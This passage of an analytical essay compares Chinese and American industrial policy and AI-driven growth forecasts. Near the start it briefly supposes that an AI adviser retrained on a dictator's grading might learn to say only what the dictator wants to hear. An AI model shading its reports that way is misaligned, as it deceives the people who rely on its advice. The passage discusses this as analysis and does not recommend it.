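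von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, gives the opposite view. Democracies have handled information better than autocracies, he argues, and of all their advantages this is the one that automation is most likely to remove. AI could process centrally the mass of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners, and a government that ignores privacy can put all its data in one place. This is convincing about the quantity of information. It is less convincing about its honesty, unless the ruler can collect it without going through frightened people. Automatic sensors allow that for many facts about production, as the first Chinese monitors did for air pollution.

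An AI adviser might also give a dictator bad news that ministers are afraid to deliver, since it has no job to lose and the dictator can consult it in private. But if the dictator's staff mark down unwelcome answers and retrain it, the dictator is in effect grading the model, and Højmark's results suggest that a well-trained model might then learn to say what the dictator wants to hear.

### Companies have managers too

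Firms in market economies also have plant managers who pad their budgets, and they would use the same AI tools to catch them. Less cheating under central planning therefore wouldn't by itself change which system is ahead. *AI as Governance*, by Farrell, treats markets, bureaucracy and democracy as ways of simplifying complex human relations, and AI's ability to sort information could change all three.

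An economy that loses more output to misreporting and target-gaming has more to gain from AI that reduces those losses. As an invented example, suppose a planned economy loses 30 percent of its potential output this way and a market economy loses 10 percent. If AI halves both losses, output rises from 70 to 85 percent of potential in the planned economy and from 90 to 95 percent in the market economy. The planned economy gains three times as much but is still less efficient, and it would have to eliminate five sixths of its losses to reach 95 percent. A lead in total output or investment could still matter more than the remaining difference in efficiency.

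Markets also have a check that doesn't depend on reports. A company whose managers hide problems from their bosses eventually runs short of customers or lenders, although the government may rescue a large bank or carmaker. When an audit shows that a steelworks is wasting half its coal, a private owner has to fix it, sell it or pay for the waste. A ministry with the same audit can keep the steelworks open because a town depends on it, or because the director is a friend of the ruler.

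## How do China and the United States compare at building physical industry today?

China makes more goods than any other country and installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, while the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. China's government keeps wasteful steelworks open, but it lets many other firms fail, including some that it helped to start. This system differs from both Soviet ministries and the American market, which makes it the most useful test of whether central direction can still speed up industry.

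### How Chinese industrial policy works

China's Communist Party and central government use five-year plans and longer programmes to name the industries they want to grow. One such programme, Made in China 2025, called in 2015 for Chinese firms to replace foreign suppliers in ten fields, from robots to aircraft. The plans set goals for whole industries and rarely tell a factory what to make. The Green Book, a supporting document for Made in China 2025, set targets for how much Chinese firms should supply, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (2026). The report finds that state support now reaches every layer of production, from raw inputs and factory equipment to services and frontier technology. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies that compete with the Chinese ones, wrote the report's preface.

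In China, provinces and cities supply most of the government money for industry. Local governments account for about 85 percent of the country's government spending. They lease out urban land, run investment funds and influence local banks. A city that wants a battery plant can offer a cheap site, a tax rebate and a loan, and it can buy shares in the company. In 2020 the city of Hefei put 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, into the electric-car maker NIO, which was close to running out of cash. NIO based its Chinese business there, and Hefei later sold most of its stake at a large profit.

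Once the Chinese government has backed an industry, the firms in it compete. For more than a decade, China subsidized purchases of electric cars from any approved maker, and hundreds of companies entered the business. The number of registered electric vehicle makers fell from around 500 in 2019 to about 100 in 2023. The government intends weak firms to fail at this stage, but a mayor whose city owns part of a failing carmaker may prefer to rescue it.

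Chinese cities differ in how well they use industrial policy. Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu used language models to read about 3 million Chinese government documents from 2000 to 2022. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies* summarizes their findings. Cities tend to support industries in which they already have an advantage. They start with cheap land and subsidies for new firms, then move on to research grants and training as the industry matures. Cities that copy other cities' policies get firms with lower revenue, profit and productivity. Some of that gap may exist because weaker cities are more likely to copy.

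### Why this is not Soviet planning

Chenggang Xu, an economist now at Stanford, calls the Chinese system regionally decentralized authoritarianism. The party in Beijing appoints, promotes and dismisses provincial leaders, but those leaders run most of the economy in their own provinces. The Soviet Union grouped its factories by industry under ministries in Moscow. A tractor factory in Ukraine answered to one ministry and depended on steel from another ministry's mill in the Urals, so nobody could change how one region worked without disrupting the others.

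A Chinese province had its own mills, machine shops and farms, so it could try something new without stopping production elsewhere. When villages in Anhui let households farm their own plots in the late 1970s, Beijing could see the harvests before spreading the practice nationwide. Where provinces resemble each other, Beijing can also judge a governor by comparison with thirty others, whereas Moscow had only one minister of coal. In Xu's account, the contest between governors worked well while Beijing mainly wanted economic growth. It works less well when Beijing wants growth, clean air and low debt at once, because officials then neglect whatever is hardest to measure.

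Market prices also coordinate much of China's industrial production. The carmaker BYD pays market prices for steel and lithium and competes for customers, so no office in Beijing has to work out how many wheels the country needs. China therefore escaped most of the calculation problem, and a good part of the knowledge problem, decades before AI could have helped with either. AI has less to fix in China than it would have had in the Soviet Union.

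### AI Plus and the robot programme

China is applying the same method to AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for AI Plus, an initiative to put AI into research, factories, shops and public services. The guidelines set targets of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In January 2026 the industry ministry added targets for manufacturing, including 1,000 industrial AI agents and 100 high-quality industrial datasets by 2027.

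Like the old Soviet targets, these count something that is easy to produce. A factory with a chatbot on its ordering page might count toward the 70 percent as much as one that has automated its welding. But Chinese factories, unlike Soviet ones, have competitors, so a manager who buys useless software loses money on it.

China's fifteenth five-year plan (2026–2030) lists embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot) among the industries of the future. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that the plan turns China's AI research towards physical applications and treats robots as a main driver of growth. *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the strategy emphasizes self-reliance and modernizing older industries.

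At the end of 2025 China's central government also launched a national venture-capital fund. The government put in 100 billion yuan and hopes that local governments, banks and private investors will bring the total to about 1 trillion. Companies had already responded to earlier state support. In November 2025 the country's planning agency counted more than 150 makers of humanoid robots and warned that too many of their products were alike.

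### Factories, robots, ships and power

The robot installations in the table come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. The robot stocks are a year older and come from China Daily (2025) and Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025). Guo and Xu give the shares of computing power. The other rows are rounded from World Bank, shipping and national energy statistics.

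| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output (value added), 2024 | about $4.7 trillion | about $2.9 trillion |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | about 53 GW |
| Growth in electricity use in 2025 | about 500 TWh | about 100 TWh |
| Share of merchant ship tonnage built, 2024 | about 55% | about 0.1% |
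| Share of world AI computing power | 15% | 75% |

China leads in everything except computing, and it leads by more in what it adds each year than in what it already has. It has about five times as many robots as the United States and installs nine times as many each year. At the 2025 rate, Chinese factories take about thirteen months to install as many robots as all American factories contain.

The table's dollar comparison understates China's physical output because Chinese goods sell for less than American ones. Its figures for generating capacity exaggerate China's lead because most of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, and a Chinese solar panel produces on average only about an eighth of its rated output. Growth in electricity use is the better measure, and China leads on it by about five to one.

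The gap is widest in shipbuilding. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calculated that one state-owned company, China State Shipbuilding, built more merchant tonnage in 2024 than American yards had built since the Second World War. The United States still builds more capable warships, but it has few merchant yards it could convert to naval work in an emergency.

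China also has far more factory workers, which accounts for most of its lead in robots. An IFR release reprinted by I-Connect007 gives China 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and ranks it behind the United States. That figure implies about 122 million Chinese factory workers, nearly ten times the American total of almost 13 million. In 2025 each country installed about 30 new robots for every 10,000 workers.

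Foreign companies still supply much of China's robot market. After ten years of a national robotics strategy, Chinese makers sold 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed there in 2025. Their share fell from 57 to 55 percent because foreign makers' sales rose 27 percent. Carmakers installed 38 percent more robots than the year before, and metal and machinery plants installed 44 percent more. The United States, where installations rose 12 percent, passed Japan to become the second-largest market.

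### What the policy costs

In *Industrial Policy in China*, IMF economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) used the financial reports of listed companies and the national land registry to value four kinds of help: cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land. They put the total at about 4 percent of GDP a year, which would be nearly $800 billion at the current size of China's economy. They also modelled how capital and labour would be spread among firms without the policies. They estimate that the policies lower China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent, because subsidies lead favoured firms to produce too much while trade and regulatory barriers hold other firms back.

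The 1.2 percent is a loss in the level of output, not its growth rate, so a country growing 5 percent a year makes it up in about three months. Most of the 4 percent isn't wasted, because it goes from taxpayers and savers to companies, which use much of it to build things. But the 1.2 percent estimate covers only capital and labour that went to the wrong firms. It leaves out companies that never started because a favoured rival got the loan, and what households would have done with the money.

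Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) find a harsher result for one industry in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, which uses data on individual yards from 1998 to 2014 to study China's drive to become the world's largest shipbuilder. They could not observe most of the subsidies, so they modeled how yards decide to open, invest, produce and close, and inferred how much support would explain those decisions. In a Cato Institute summary of a 2021 draft, also titled *Industrial Policy Implementation*, they estimate that support from 2006 to 2013 totaled 624 billion yuan, or about $96 billion. New yards received 431 billion yuan to help them open, mostly through cheap coastal land, while 156 billion went to production and 37 billion to investment.

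The policy raised investment in Chinese shipbuilding by 140 percent, the number of new yards by 120 percent, and China's share of the world market by 40 percent. Almost three quarters of the increase in market share came at the expense of yards in other countries. Chinese shipbuilders gained 153 billion yuan in profit, and ship buyers around the world gained 288 billion from lower prices. Together these gains fell well short of the policy's cost of 624 billion yuan. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The returns to industrial policy* (2025), Myrto Kalouptsidi put the return at 20 cents for each dollar.

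Free land caused most of the damage. A yard that expects to make money will open without a subsidy, so offering free land to everyone mainly attracts yards that would otherwise expect to lose money. The subsidies also peaked in 2006, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive, and the 2008 financial crisis then left many of the new yards idle. The government banned new yards in 2009 and later limited its support to firms on a "white list". That improved the return on the subsidies, but the list favoured state-owned companies and left out some of the most efficient yards. An AI with access to the yards' accounts could have identified the efficient ones, as the three economists did, but it could not have made officials choose them over state-owned companies.

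Governments have reasons other than profit to want ships. Barwick and her co-authors calculate that the larger world fleet cut freight rates by 6 percent and raised China's trade by 5 percent, or $144 billion a year. The economic gain is not the same size as the rise in trade, and they do not estimate it. They found little evidence that shipbuilding helped other Chinese industries or that yards learned from each other's experience. But the government did get the shipyards, and a state that wants industrial capacity for its own sake may accept losing 80 cents on each dollar.

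Solar panels and electric cars have followed a similar course. By the end of 2024 the world's factories, most of them in China, could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, about twice what the world was installing. The largest Chinese makers sold panels below cost and lost billions of dollars. China's car plants can also make about twice as many cars as they sell. In May 2025 BYD cut some of its prices by about a third, and other carmakers followed. Cato Institute's *Chinese Industrial Policy* argues that such industrial policies produce far more losers than winners, even in electric cars. Cato opposes industrial policy everywhere, but Chinese officials also complain about the price war, which they call involution, meaning competition that wears everyone out and gains nothing.

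Suppose the market can absorb the output of ten panel factories, and 25 provinces each back one. Each province counts the jobs and taxes from its own factory, while most of the harm from lower prices falls on the other 24. All 25 factories open and run at 40 percent of capacity. A provincial government may keep its factory open with new loans, hoping another province gives up first. Kornai blamed soft budgets like these for shortages in planned economies, but in China they lead to gluts, because the factories' customers buy only what they can afford.

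Beijing can already see all 25 factories coming without the help of AI. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked in a speech whether every province really had to go into AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Provinces duplicate each other's projects because their leaders gain from it, and better forecasts would not change that unless Beijing also changed how it promotes those leaders. Reducing the duplication might also make it harder to find the best companies. Hundreds of failed carmakers were an expensive way to find BYD, but no planner in 2009 knew that BYD would win.

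China sells much of the surplus abroad, and other countries increasingly resist. The Council on Geostrategy's *Chinese industrial policy trade and the global order* (2025) reports that Brazil, Mexico and Turkey have acted to protect their industries from cheap Chinese goods.

### Smart authoritarianism, or a dead end?

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks China has overcome the usual weakness of autocracies. Under what Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma, a ruler who controls society tightly will stifle innovation, while one who loosens control may be overthrown. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes Lind's view that the Communist Party avoided this dilemma by keeping political control while selectively opening the economy. It let students and scientists work abroad, let foreign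 companies invest and bring technology with them, and gave private firms and universities considerable freedom under party supervision. Repression became more selective and preventive, and it now relies partly on AI surveillance.

Lind mostly cites results. China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025. Its firms lead or compete with the leaders in electric vehicles, clean energy, drones and high-speed rail, and are catching up quickly in industrial robots. The index partly counts patents, which Chinese local governments long paid companies to file. Drone sales are stronger evidence because customers bought the drones without being paid to.

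Guo and Xu see the same successes as isolated breakthroughs, like the Soviet satellite Sputnik. They argue that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations that build on each other, which in turn need secure property rights, independent courts, private investors who take risks, and customers with money. The Communist Party controls the courts and banks and can give orders to private companies. It also channels money into state projects and away from households, which therefore can't buy enough of what Chinese factories make. Prices across the economy fell in 2023, 2024 and 2025. More automation would add to supply, but Guo and Xu say it cannot fix a shortage of demand.

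Their claim that no industrial revolution has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism is too strong. Britain in the 1780s let only a small minority of men vote, and Germany led the world in chemicals under an emperor. Both had fairly secure property and competing private firms, which may be what mattered. China has many competing firms, but their property is less secure.

Another step in the argument is that high American wages create strong demand for automation. This is plausible, but Chinese factories install about as many robots per worker as American ones, despite much lower wages and weak consumer demand. Subsidies and a shrinking workforce explain some of this.

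Guo and Xu make a stronger case about computing. The United States has five times as much AI computing power as China, and US export controls limit the advanced chips that China can buy. Guo and Xu also expect censorship and rivalry between government departments to lower the quality of Chinese data. An industrial explosion that relied on AI workers would need a lot of computing power, so a country with most of the factories but few of the chips would have trouble staffing its factories.

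Both sides accept many of the same facts. Lind concedes that China has an ageing population, a property slump, heavy debts and involution, and acknowledges critics' argument that its innovation has not yet raised productivity. Lind still argues that the party has got through serious problems before, and that other governments should plan for a China that remains strong. Planning for that is sensible for a defence ministry, but it doesn't show that the problems will pass.

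There is less disagreement on the narrower question of who can build factories fastest. Guo and Xu deny that China can lead a technological revolution, but they say it can mobilize enormous resources. Lind gives central control only part of the credit, arguing that China succeeded because the party held back from running everything and that a more controlling party might lose the gains from that restraint.

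### America's data centres

The largest American construction effort is private. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and it expects that to rise another 75 percent in 2026. That would bring the total to about $700 billion, close to the yearly value of all Chinese industrial support. Five companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. Satellite images show that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months.

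American companies are building AI infrastructure without a government order because they expect to sell AI services, much as contractors rushed into war production in 1942. The work now costs more than the companies can fund themselves, so construction could slow quickly if lenders and investors changed their minds. Beijing can keep building through a bad year, which is an advantage if the project is sound but leads to large losses if it isn't.

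Electricity is now one of the main limits. The IEA forecast in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from 485 in 2025 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. It also reports that in several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system supplies at its peak.

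The world has enough power for new data centres. Their electricity use worldwide is expected to rise between 2025 and 2030 by about as much as China's total use grew in 2025 alone. The difficulty is getting the power to the sites. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. In the United States, a long line may need approval from several states, federal agencies and hundreds of landowners. In 2006, developers proposed the SunZia line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, but they did not begin building it until 2023.

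China's main grid company is state-owned and builds ahead of demand. In January 2026 it announced plans to invest 4 trillion yuan, about $570 billion, by 2030. It does not need AI to do this, because it can raise the money cheaply and local opponents have few ways to stop a transmission line.

American companies have tried to avoid the grid by generating their own power from natural gas. About a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. An AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so a site has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating equipment than its average demand requires. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, so the wait for turbines may be no shorter than the wait for a grid connection. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Companies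 have also signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Equipment shortages and slow permitting also hold the companies back. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Transformers and power electronics are scarce, and some depend on materials from a few producers, notably in China. Planning offices cannot keep up with applications, and residents worried about electricity bills oppose many of the projects. In 1942 the War Production Board dealt with shortages like these by deciding who got what, whereas today the companies bid against each other for scarce supplies.

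### Washington buys in

The American government has begun to intervene more directly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and offer federal land for them. That month the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, because Chinese competitors could otherwise undercut it. In August the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive in grants. It also holds a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it block some plant closures. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in the missile-motor business of L3Harris, an arms company.

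Some of these tools resemble China's, but the US government uses them with less competition. Hefei competed with other cities for NIO, and NIO competed with hundreds of other carmakers. The US government has mostly negotiated with one company at a time, often the only American supplier. That is a reasonable way to keep a mine open, but it leaves officials with no rival firm to compare the company with. American states come closer to the Chinese pattern when they offer competing tax breaks for data centres, though they too may subsidise projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

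The sums are also small next to private investment. The stake in Intel cost less than the largest technology companies spend in a week at their 2026 rate. Washington can influence a few weak points in the supply chain this way, but it doesn't direct investment, materials or labour across the economy.

### Has AI itself made anything faster?

Nobody has yet shown that AI is speeding up construction or manufacturing across either country. Most of China's lead predates useful AI. China passed the United States in manufacturing output around 2010 and became the largest buyer of industrial robots in 2013. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, so the number of robots is a poor measure of AI use. The International Federation of Robotics, whose members sell robots, credits AI and better cameras with making robots more capable, and easier programming with making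 them cheaper to install, but it doesn't estimate how many more robots factories bought as a result.

Companies are building data centres to run AI, but that is different from AI helping to build them. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its first large data centre, in Memphis, running in 122 days by putting the computers in an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines. This took money and a willingness to skip the usual queue for power.

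The IEA's figures for industry are mostly estimates of what AI could do. It calculates that AI could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive industries. AI can also help grid operators carry more power on existing lines, which might delay the need for some of the slow construction that limits data centres. But energy companies told the agency that a shortage of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI.

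The best direct evidence on how AI affects manufacturing comes from American factories, and it is mixed. Kristina McElheran, an economist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues used US Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021 to compare manufacturers that adopted AI with those that did not. Productivity fell at first because firms had to reorganize work around the new tools, and the drop was largest at older plants. Early adopters later grew faster than similar firms. The data predate current AI systems, which are far more capable, so gains today could be larger and come sooner, though they would probably still start slowly wherever managers have to rebuild a production line to use AI.

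China may soon provide a better test. If provinces adopt AI Plus at different times, economists could compare factories before and after, as Lane did with South Korea's heavy industry. They would need to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the cheap loans that come with the program. Electricity and freight records would be more reliable evidence than the provinces' own reports.

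## Would forced investment matter more if machines replaced human labour?

Chinese and American factories still need people to run them, and a shortage of workers for new machines was part of what slowed Soviet growth. That limit would disappear if machines run by AI could do every factory job and build new factories. A government that can force its people to save would then gain much more from doing so.

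### From guided workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can correct them in real time and coordinate hundreds of people on a complicated project. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this guidance would double the average worker's output, that better management would triple the average firm's output, and that office workers who lost their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise output about twelvefold, which they round to tenfold. An online summary of *The Industrial Explosion* predicts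 this gain within a few years.

The estimate is probably too high. Part of what makes a firm well run is having good workers, so multiplying the gains from better management and better workers counts some of the improvement twice. Better workers also need more equipment to produce all they can, because a rolling mill has a top speed however good its crew is. In the simple growth equation with capital's share at 0.4, ten times as much effective labour with the same machines raises output only about fourfold. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, by the researcher Damon Binder, also gives a smaller estimate of the potential gain from better management. It estimates that plants at the 90th percentile of an industry make about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant, and that AI could close only about a third of that gap.

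The second stage starts when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the robots would multiply. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to make as much capital as it uses. Capable AI managers might cut that to a year or less. Alternatively, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year each would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would lengthen this to between one and two years, and free AI engineers would bring it back to about one. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

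The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small things can copy themselves faster, and Davidson and Hadshar cite fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as evidence that machines might eventually do the same. No one has built anything like this, so the case for a race between states depends on the first two stages.

### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaces the rough estimates with data on 402 American industries. Binder, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts all its output back into production.

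Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity. A factory with 100 machines makes 100 new ones a year, and its power plants cost as much as 60 machines. The whole system is worth 160 machines and produces 100 a year, so it can grow by 62.5 percent a year. If power plants cost twice as much, the system is worth 220 machines and can grow by only 45 percent. Von Neumann's method calculates this growth rate for any number of industries by finding the mix in which every industry grows at the same rate and no output goes to waste.

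Binder took the inputs from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, added the equipment each industry holds and the rate at which it wears out, and assumed that robots and computers replaced all the workers. Physical output could then double roughly every year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested half of what it produced. The more technical posts behind the article, starting with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, show how these estimates change with the assumptions.

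| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, costlier mining, construction delays, factories running emergency hours | 1.2 years |
| The same, but factories never stop | 9 months |
| Tenfold cost of robots and computing, today's factory hours, no delays | just over 2 years |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Best existing methods, redesigned for cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

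The estimates assume an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes mostly services and consumer goods, and shifting it would take years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder used electricity and other utilities to measure the size of the economy, since everything needs energy and power plants are slow to build. With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay before new capacity starts operating, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second.

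Binder measures physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change too much for GDP to be meaningful. A country that doubled its output of steel, robots and power plants might see little change in its GDP if all three became cheap. Military strength depends more on physical output than on GDP.

### What would break the calculation?

The largest assumption is that AGI exists and can control robots well enough to do every necessary job. Binder says that current AI is not close to this and does not forecast when it will be. A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to show how likely it is. That seems right. If machines never learn to repair a leaking hydraulic press, growth slows once all the human repairers are busy. Binder replies that if people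 had to keep doing one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short.

Readers of Binder's posts raised the supply of advanced chips as another limit. Chip plants take years to build and depend on a few suppliers. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, so it could spend much more on them without slowing much. But Binder admitted that the tables might obscure the problem because they count chips as part of a larger industry. This doubt is especially serious for China, which has many factories and far fewer chips.

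Raw materials look like less of a constraint. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive ore would slow growth only a little. But oil would run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold, which is one reason the doubling time lengthens when Binder switches to solar or nuclear power.

Economists who study ordinary growth expect far less growth. RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, simulated 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents would add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with limiting AI to tools. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that AI will speed up science and technology sharply but disputes the growth theory behind forecasts of explosive output. Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a claim about technology, that full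 automation will not happen.

### Why saving sets the pace when labour is free

The growth rate of a country's capital is

g = s·(Y/K) − d

where s is the reinvestment rate, the share of output that a country uses to build more productive capacity, Y/K is the output it gets each year from a unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out annually. The formula is true of any economy, but what happens to Y/K depends on whether workers are scarce.

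Suppose a country has a fixed workforce and no technical progress. It reinvests 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and each unit of capital yields 0.25 units of output. Capital growth is then 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.05, which is zero. If the government forces the reinvestment rate up to 40 percent, capital grows 5 percent in the first year. But the same workers have to run more machines, so output per unit of capital falls until it reaches 0.125, where growth is zero again. If capital's share of income is 0.4, output levels off 59 percent higher. Forced investment under Stalin and Mao produced a one-time gain of this kind, on top of the gain from moving people off the land.

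If machines do all the work, a new machine does not need a new worker, so output per unit of capital (Y/K) can hold steady as capital grows. The economist Philip Trammell, of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, compares capital today to hammers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, he argues that once robots can hold the hammers, a lower saving rate permanently reduces growth, unlike when growth comes mainly from labour-saving inventions.

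The table assumes that each year a unit of capital yields 0.8 units of output and 10 percent of capital wears out. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by g.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate, g | Doubling time | Output after five years, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 12 months | 33 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 17 months | 12 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 28 months | 4.5 |
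| 25% | 0.10 | 83 months | 1.6 |

Binder's doubling times give a smaller gap than the table does. An economy that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, and one that doubles every 20 months grows 8-fold. The 20 months seem to be twice a fastest doubling time of about ten months that the headline rounds up to a year. Binder also takes the reinvested half from what is left after the economy has replaced its worn-out machines. The table takes replacements out of the reinvested share, which slows the low saver more. Either way, the country that reinvests everything ends up four to seven times larger than the one that reinvests half, though they started equal and have the same technology.

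### What an authoritarian state could do with this

China already invests about 40 percent of its GDP and the United States a little over 20 percent, and an authoritarian government could push the share higher by holding down wages and pensions. Binder's *Part 1* illustrates the effect of saving more with two countries of equal size, each able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if it saves everything. If one does and the other saves half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

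Forcing people to consume less might also do less damage to production than it used to. Peasants slaughtered their animals when the state took their grain, and Soviet workers hid how much they could produce. Robots would keep working even if citizens went without. Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* adds that loyal AI officials and soldiers could let a ruler govern without any large group of human supporters, which would remove one of the main reasons dictators have had to share what the economy produces.

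Yet in the first years, forcing people to save more would hardly speed up the industrial buildup. The table gives Binder's estimates of how many years energy output would take to double for the first time. The lag is the time between paying for a new plant and using it.

| Share of output reinvested | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| About 70% or more | 4.1 | about 5.7 |

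Raising the saving rate from 50 to 70 percent saves only about two months, because industries such as machine tools can grow only so fast, and buying less bread or fewer haircuts doesn't produce lathes. Cutting half a year from the lag saves well over a year in every row. A state that can clear land and overrule objectors therefore gains more at this stage than one that can force its people to save more than half their income. Objectors have the most power in energy, the slowest of the sectors that growth depends on, as the long delay to the SunZia power line showed.

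Delay continues to matter once growth is fast. Binder's *Part 3* describes a one-industry economy where output goes into new capital that starts work after a wait of T years. If capital could otherwise grow at a rate a, the actual rate g solves

g = a·e^(−g·T)

With a at 0.7, the economy doubles every 12 months if there is no wait, every 16 months if the wait, T, is half a year, and every 24 months if it is two years. A government that keeps building sites moving could gain about as much as one that forces up saving. A delay does less harm if it comes before a company has committed its materials. If a company waits for a permit before ordering steel, someone else can use the steel, but a lawsuit that halts a half-built factory ties up everything already in it. Democracies can achieve some of this speed too, as xAI's data centre in Memphis showed. The fastest large plant that Binder cites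 is the Shanghai factory that Tesla, an American company, built in 168 days.

Redirecting existing factories would help least. Binder let the model dismantle any part of the existing capital stock and build robots and machinery from the components. This brought the first doubling forward by a few months at most, even with almost no waste. Most of what a country owns is housing, shops and hospitals, which are little use for making machines, and much of the rest supplies things that people need. Binder's model does not let living standards fall below today's. A dictatorship could let them fall, but it would still be constrained by how fast machine-making industries can expand. Davidson and Hadshar think that existing factories would shorten the early doublings of robots in particular. This is compatible with Binder's finding, because a few car plants could start making robots long before the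 rest of the economy changes.

A state can also make up for weak consumer demand. One reader asked Binder who would buy a car every other day in an economy growing this fast, and another replied that governments could have an arms race, which could absorb unlimited output. If China's government ordered robots and missiles from factories that are now partly idle, weak consumption would no longer limit the number of factories, though people would be no better off.

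### Would private investors build just as much?

Binder expects investors to pour money into automated industry without being forced to. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks, and any investor who could buy one would. American companies are borrowing to build data centres with much less certain returns, which suggests that Binder is right.

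How much people would save in total is harder to predict. In a standard economic model, the best growth rate for a society that values its own consumption is

g = (r − p)/h

Here r is the fastest possible growth rate, p is how heavily people discount the future, and h is how quickly the value they place on extra consumption falls as they get richer. Estimates of h mostly lie between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists gave an average of 1.35. If r is 0.7 and p is 0.02, an h of 1.35 gives a growth rate of 0.50, which doubles output in 16 or 17 months. With an h of 2, doubling takes about two years. An economy that reinvested everything would double its output in a year, so one that relied on voluntary saving would grow more slowly, but the gap would be much smaller than present saving rates suggest.

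The weak point is p, which measures how strongly people prefer money now to money later. It rises if people think that a war, a disaster or their own government may take away their savings. Chinese entrepreneurs have less secure property than American ones, so they have more reason to want their money now. An authoritarian state may then have to force saving partly because it has made people afraid to save. Binder says in *Part 2* that there is no good reason to trust any one model of saving in an economy changing this fast, and tests a range of fixed saving rates instead.

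Trammell gives a reason for the private saving rate to rise over time. When nearly all income comes from capital, the people who save most will own a growing share of the economy, so their habits will increasingly determine the average. Trammell also thinks this would make inequality extreme and proposes heavy, progressive taxes on capital to prevent it, while accepting that they would slow growth. Redistribution may be the largest disadvantage for a democracy, because people who had lost their wages to machines would vote for a share of the output and spend most of it, while an autocracy would not have to give them a share.

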